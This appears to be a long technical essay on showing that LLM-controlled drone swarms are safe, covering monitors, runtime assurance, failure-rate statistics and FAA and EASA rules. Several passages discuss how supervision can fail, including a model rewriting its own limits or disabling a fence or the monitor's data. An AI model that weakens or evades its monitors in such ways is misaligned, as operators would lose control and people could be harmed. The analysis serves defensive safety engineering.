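Rules can also conflict so that the monitor blocks every action. Suppose one rule requires a drone with a low battery to land immediately, while another forbids landing when people are below. If both conditions hold, the drone breaks a rule whether it lands or stays up. *LogicGuard* (2025) handles such deadlocks by having a language model replace the conflicting rules. The robot can then move again, but a limit that a model can rewrite is no longer independent of the model. A designer could let the model change only less important rules and rank the hard limits in advance.

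Finally, a monitor may act too late, when no safe action remains. In the earlier head-on example, a monitor that waits until the drones are 5 m apart can't prevent a collision, even if it orders both to brake. For this kind of limit, the monitor needs either a predicted path, as in Nelson and colleagues' model, or a safety filter below it.

### What the explanation contributes

After the monitor blocks an action, the agent still needs another way to reach its goal. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the enforcement systems it covers can only block an action, log it or abort the task. Agent-C can replace a single tool call, but none of the systems produces a new sequence of steps that satisfies every rule and continues towards the goal. The model has to plan those steps, and the monitor's explanation of the block gives it information it can use to do so.

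Yang and colleagues argue that a model whose action is blocked without an explanation is likely to try a similar action again, because nothing in its context shows what was wrong. The *CAPE* results support this, since even a bare failure message helped far more than trying the model's other suggestions.

The explanation can also be wrong without making the vehicle unsafe. If it leads the model to propose another forbidden action, the monitor blocks that too. Suppose a model follows a warning 80% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If the program only warns, the model breaks the limit in 20% of cases. If the program also blocks, the model never breaks it, provided that the monitor is correct, and the chance that it still has no acceptable action after three attempts is

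$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%.$$

At three seconds per turn, those attempts take nine seconds. The monitor therefore has to move the drone somewhere it can wait safely, such as a hover point away from other drones' paths, before asking the model for a new plan.

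## What evidence would a safety regulator need?

In the last example, we assumed that the model followed 80% of warnings and that the monitor was always correct. A regulator would want evidence for both assumptions before the first flight.

Engineers call protection against a particular hazard a safety function. A claim about a safety function states what it does, how often it may fail and the conditions under which the claim holds. For a swarm of up to ten drones, the claim might be that no two come within 5 m of each other, with less than one failure in 100,000 flight hours, at speeds up to 5 m/s, in winds below 8 m/s and with position errors under 1 m. These conditions are called the operating domain. The failure rate means little without them, because strong wind, for example, can make an otherwise safe swarm unsafe.

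The evidence comes from analysis as well as tests. For a safety filter, analysis reduces the safety claim to quantities that are easy to measure. A team can record thousands of braking manoeuvres in a few weeks, along with position errors and delays, and use those measurements to calculate separation. For a guardrail prompt, nobody can yet prove from a model's parameters that it will obey the prompt in every context, so the safety claim rests almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour.

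### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 30.

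| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

GLM-4.7 passed all ten of its simulated surveys with the planner, but ten runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about one in four on that mission.

If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A team therefore needs $T \approx 3/\lambda$ hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$. For a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, it needs about 300,000 hours. That is 34 years of continuous flight for one swarm, or just over a year for 100 swarms flying eight hours a day. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 474,000 hours in total. A simulator can get through these hours faster, but the team then has to show that the simulator is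 realistic.

High scores per decision can also be misleading. A model that obeys a limit in 99.9% of decisions gets through 500 independent decisions without a breach only

$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. To get through 99% of such missions, it could disobey only about once in 50,000 decisions. Showing that would take about 150,000 decisions without a failure, which is only five days of computing at three seconds each. The number of tests is therefore manageable. It is harder to make them independent and similar to the decisions the model will face in flight.

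### Errors that are not independent

Suppose a model fails every time in 1% of traffic situations and never fails in the rest. A team picks ten situations at random and runs each one 100 times. It has about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of seeing no failures. The team might then treat its 1,000 clean runs as independent and report a failure rate below 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%. Running the same ten situations more times would not reveal the mistake.

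Errors can also spread within a run because the model's earlier output stays in its context, as with the air traffic models that kept answering "Roger". Asking a model to check its own command has a similar weakness. If the command and the check are each wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, but this could rise to once in 100 if the same misunderstanding causes both errors.

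If errors are grouped, more missions can be free of breaches. With 99.9% obedience, all the disobedience might fall in one mission out of every thousand, leaving 99.9% of missions free of breaches instead of 61%. But in that one mission the model would disobey every time, so repeating the warning would not help.

### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It is more relevant to a warehouse robot than to a drone, because standards for machinery and process plants build on it, while aviation has its own software standards. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The rates below are for functions that operate often or continuously, such as maintaining separation.

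| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

The example claim of less than one failure in 100,000 hours only just reaches the lowest level.

Developers rarely try to show these rates for software by counting hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard treats its faults as mistakes in specification, design or coding, and calls for a development process that prevents and finds them. Developers write down the safety requirements and trace each one through the design and code to a test. They also use methods such as static analysis and formal proof, with stricter methods at higher levels. Assessors with some independence from the developers review the result.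 Before any later change, developers analyse which parts it could affect, and they retest those parts afterwards.

A guardrail prompt fits this process badly. A developer can trace the requirement "keep 5 m apart" to a sentence in the prompt, but can't trace that sentence through the model to its output. The 2010 edition also recommends against "artificial intelligence fault correction" at levels 2 to 4. That entry predates large language models, but it comes close to describing a program that detects a problem and asks a model to correct it.

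### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple component that engineers can verify supervises the complex one and takes over when necessary, so the complex one doesn't need to be verified. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex runs a sophisticated controller as long as the system stays in a region from which a simple, trusted controller can still recover.

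ASTM turned the approach into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard surrounds a "complex function" with a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch that selects which command reaches the aircraft. In an LLM-controlled swarm, the model and most of the agent program would be the complex function. The monitor would predict how close each pair of drones will come to each other, and the recovery function might stop the drones or send them to separate altitudes.

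The benefit shows up in the arithmetic. Let $D$ be the number of times per hour that the model's commands would break the limit, and $f$ the probability that the supervising components fail to prevent it. The rate of breaches is

$$\lambda = D f.$$

If the model causes ten conflicts an hour and $f$ is one in a million, the swarm breaks the limit once in 100,000 hours. A guardrail prompt that halves the number of conflicts also halves $\lambda$, but a developer who wants credit for this has to show that it holds throughout the operating domain. A more cautious developer would claim no credit for the prompt and assume that the model may send the worst possible command at any moment.

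Someone still has to show that $f$ is small. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million recoveries without a failure. A short program with few states is much easier to analyse than a language model, so proofs and code review can supply part of the evidence.

The argument also depends on the supervising components being independent of the model. If the model can switch off a fence or supply the monitor's position data, a model error can disable the supervision. Recovery also has to work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. For a swarm, that includes all ten drones recovering at once.

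### American rules for drones out of sight

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The rules are due to become Part 108 of the US aviation regulations. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The requirements below come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

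Much of the responsibility for separation would go to automated data service providers, which the FAA would approve and regulate. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* lists two of their services. Strategic deconfliction resolves conflicts between flight plans, and conformance monitoring checks that drones follow those plans. An operator could provide both services itself if it met the same requirements. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would also carry technology that automatically detects and avoids other cooperating aircraft.

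Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that drones would usually have right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast, except in the controlled airspace around busier airports, near aircraft taking off or landing, and over the most densely populated areas. In that controlled airspace and over those populated areas, drones would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the agency asked for more comments on how crewed aircraft could make themselves detectable.

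Neither FAA document mentions AI or language models, and neither gives a minimum distance between drones. The proposal would set out what the aircraft and services must achieve. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates, and would keep the test data and a record of each configuration.

The FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, so it would probably review an LLM-controlled swarm individually. An agent that invents routes during a flight could also conflict with strategic deconfliction, which depends on knowing the route in advance. The operator could keep the whole swarm inside a reserved block of airspace, but would then need its own way to keep the drones apart within it.

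### European guidance on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

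The November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. It doesn't cover an agent like the one in the Web-of-Drones system, which no one supervises during the run and which fits EASA's highest level, "advanced automation". It also doesn't yet cover the LLMs that such agents use. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later.

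A concept paper from June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, according to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper includes them and strictly limits how critical their task may be. Such limits would make it hard to rely on a language model for separation, although the concept paper isn't binding.

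EASA has also looked at less critical uses of language models. It put a Lufthansa investigation of an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant on the agenda of a research event (EASA, 2025).

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said applicants should declare the system's purpose and the limits of its operating domain. They should validate it in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, control its configuration, and monitor it after deployment for declining performance and unexpected behaviour. The paper sets no separation distance, but EASA holds that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations. A swarm would therefore have to meet the same separation standard as a conventional system.

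In one passage, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if something independent fully verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This reasoning is close to that of runtime assurance. The passage concerns tools such as those for data analysis, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a model whose commands pass through a verified filter.

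### Taking the controllers' exam

Air traffic control already has a regulated way to judge whether a person can keep aircraft apart. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted this assessment for AI agents in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They used the five-month basic course that NATS, the British air traffic service, gives new trainees. Agents can practise on about 30 simulated exercises, while the final exercises stay hidden until the test.

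Each assessment consists of three 30-minute runs. Instructors watch the agent control traffic and write a report on each run, and a certified assessor uses the reports to pass or fail the agent on each of four skills. The team tested two prototypes, neither of them a language model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the best set of flight paths.

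| Agent and test date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record no loss of separation, which on this course means less than 5 nautical miles horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. The course requires controllers to ensure separation as well as maintain it. For example, if an aircraft has to climb through the level of another whose path it crosses, the controller can ensure separation by first clearing it to 1,000 feet below the other, so that the two stay apart even if no further instruction gets through. Clearing the full climb because the aircraft should pass in time relies on the wind, the climb rate and the pilot's response.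 The assessors noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk.

The main strength of the method is that an expert can tell a safe plan from a lucky one after a single run, whereas a count of collisions, like the one in the swarm tests, gives both the same score. The experts' judgements were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs by trainees and agents, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were no less consistent about the agents than about the trainees.

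But three half-hour runs can't establish a low failure rate. With no losses of separation in 1.5 hours, the 95% limit is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{3}{1.5\text{ hours}} = 2 \text{ per hour}.$$

The same is true of a human trainee, but the basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training. Examiners also have long experience of how people who pass these exercises perform later, but no such experience with a new kind of software. An agent might do well in all three exercises and fail a slightly different one that any trainee would find easy.

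Carvell and colleagues left radio communication and human factors out of the assessment and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. They also revised Hawk after reading the assessors' first report, so some of its later improvement may be specific to this kind of exercise. The framework accepts any agent that can send commands to the simulator, so a team could enter a language model. Passing would be evidence that the model uses sound technique, at least in that simulator.

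### When the prompt or the model changes

Evidence about a prompt applies to a particular combination of model version, settings, core prompt, guardrail texts, tool descriptions and agent program. Small changes to any of these can affect the agent's behavior. For example, switching on Grok 4.20's reasoning mode stopped it from cutting the motors. The wording of the user's requests can also have an effect, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' purchasing tests.

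An operator can't control when a provider updates a hosted model or the software that runs it, or when the provider eventually retires old versions. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways AI can differ from conventional software. An operator can avoid these changes by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on its own hardware, but it then misses the provider's improvements.

Engineers can often limit retesting after a change to ordinary software. For example, if a geofence runs as a separate module, new landing code can't alter its calculations. But a new sentence in a prompt becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards, so a correction to the landing instructions could also affect how the model handles crossing paths.

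Most small edits to a prompt probably change little, so a regulator could accept a comparison of the old and new prompts in the same scenarios instead of requiring a team to start testing again after every edit. The comparison would reveal a large drop in performance, but the team would need well over a million runs of each prompt to detect a rise from one failure in 100,000 runs to two.

Because prompts are so easy to revise, developers can also fool themselves by choosing the best of many. Suppose a team writes 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each one 30 times. The chance that a given version passes all 30 runs is only 4%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

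$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{30})^{20} \approx 58\%.$$

The team would probably pick that version and conclude that its failure rate was below 10%. To avoid this mistake, it has to retest the chosen prompt on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

Runtime assurance makes these revisions less of a problem. If the case for separation doesn't depend on any assumption about the model's output, it still holds after a prompt change, as long as the monitor, the recovery function and the vehicles stay the same. The team still has to check that missions succeed with the new wording, but a few dozen runs may be enough to catch a bad edit.
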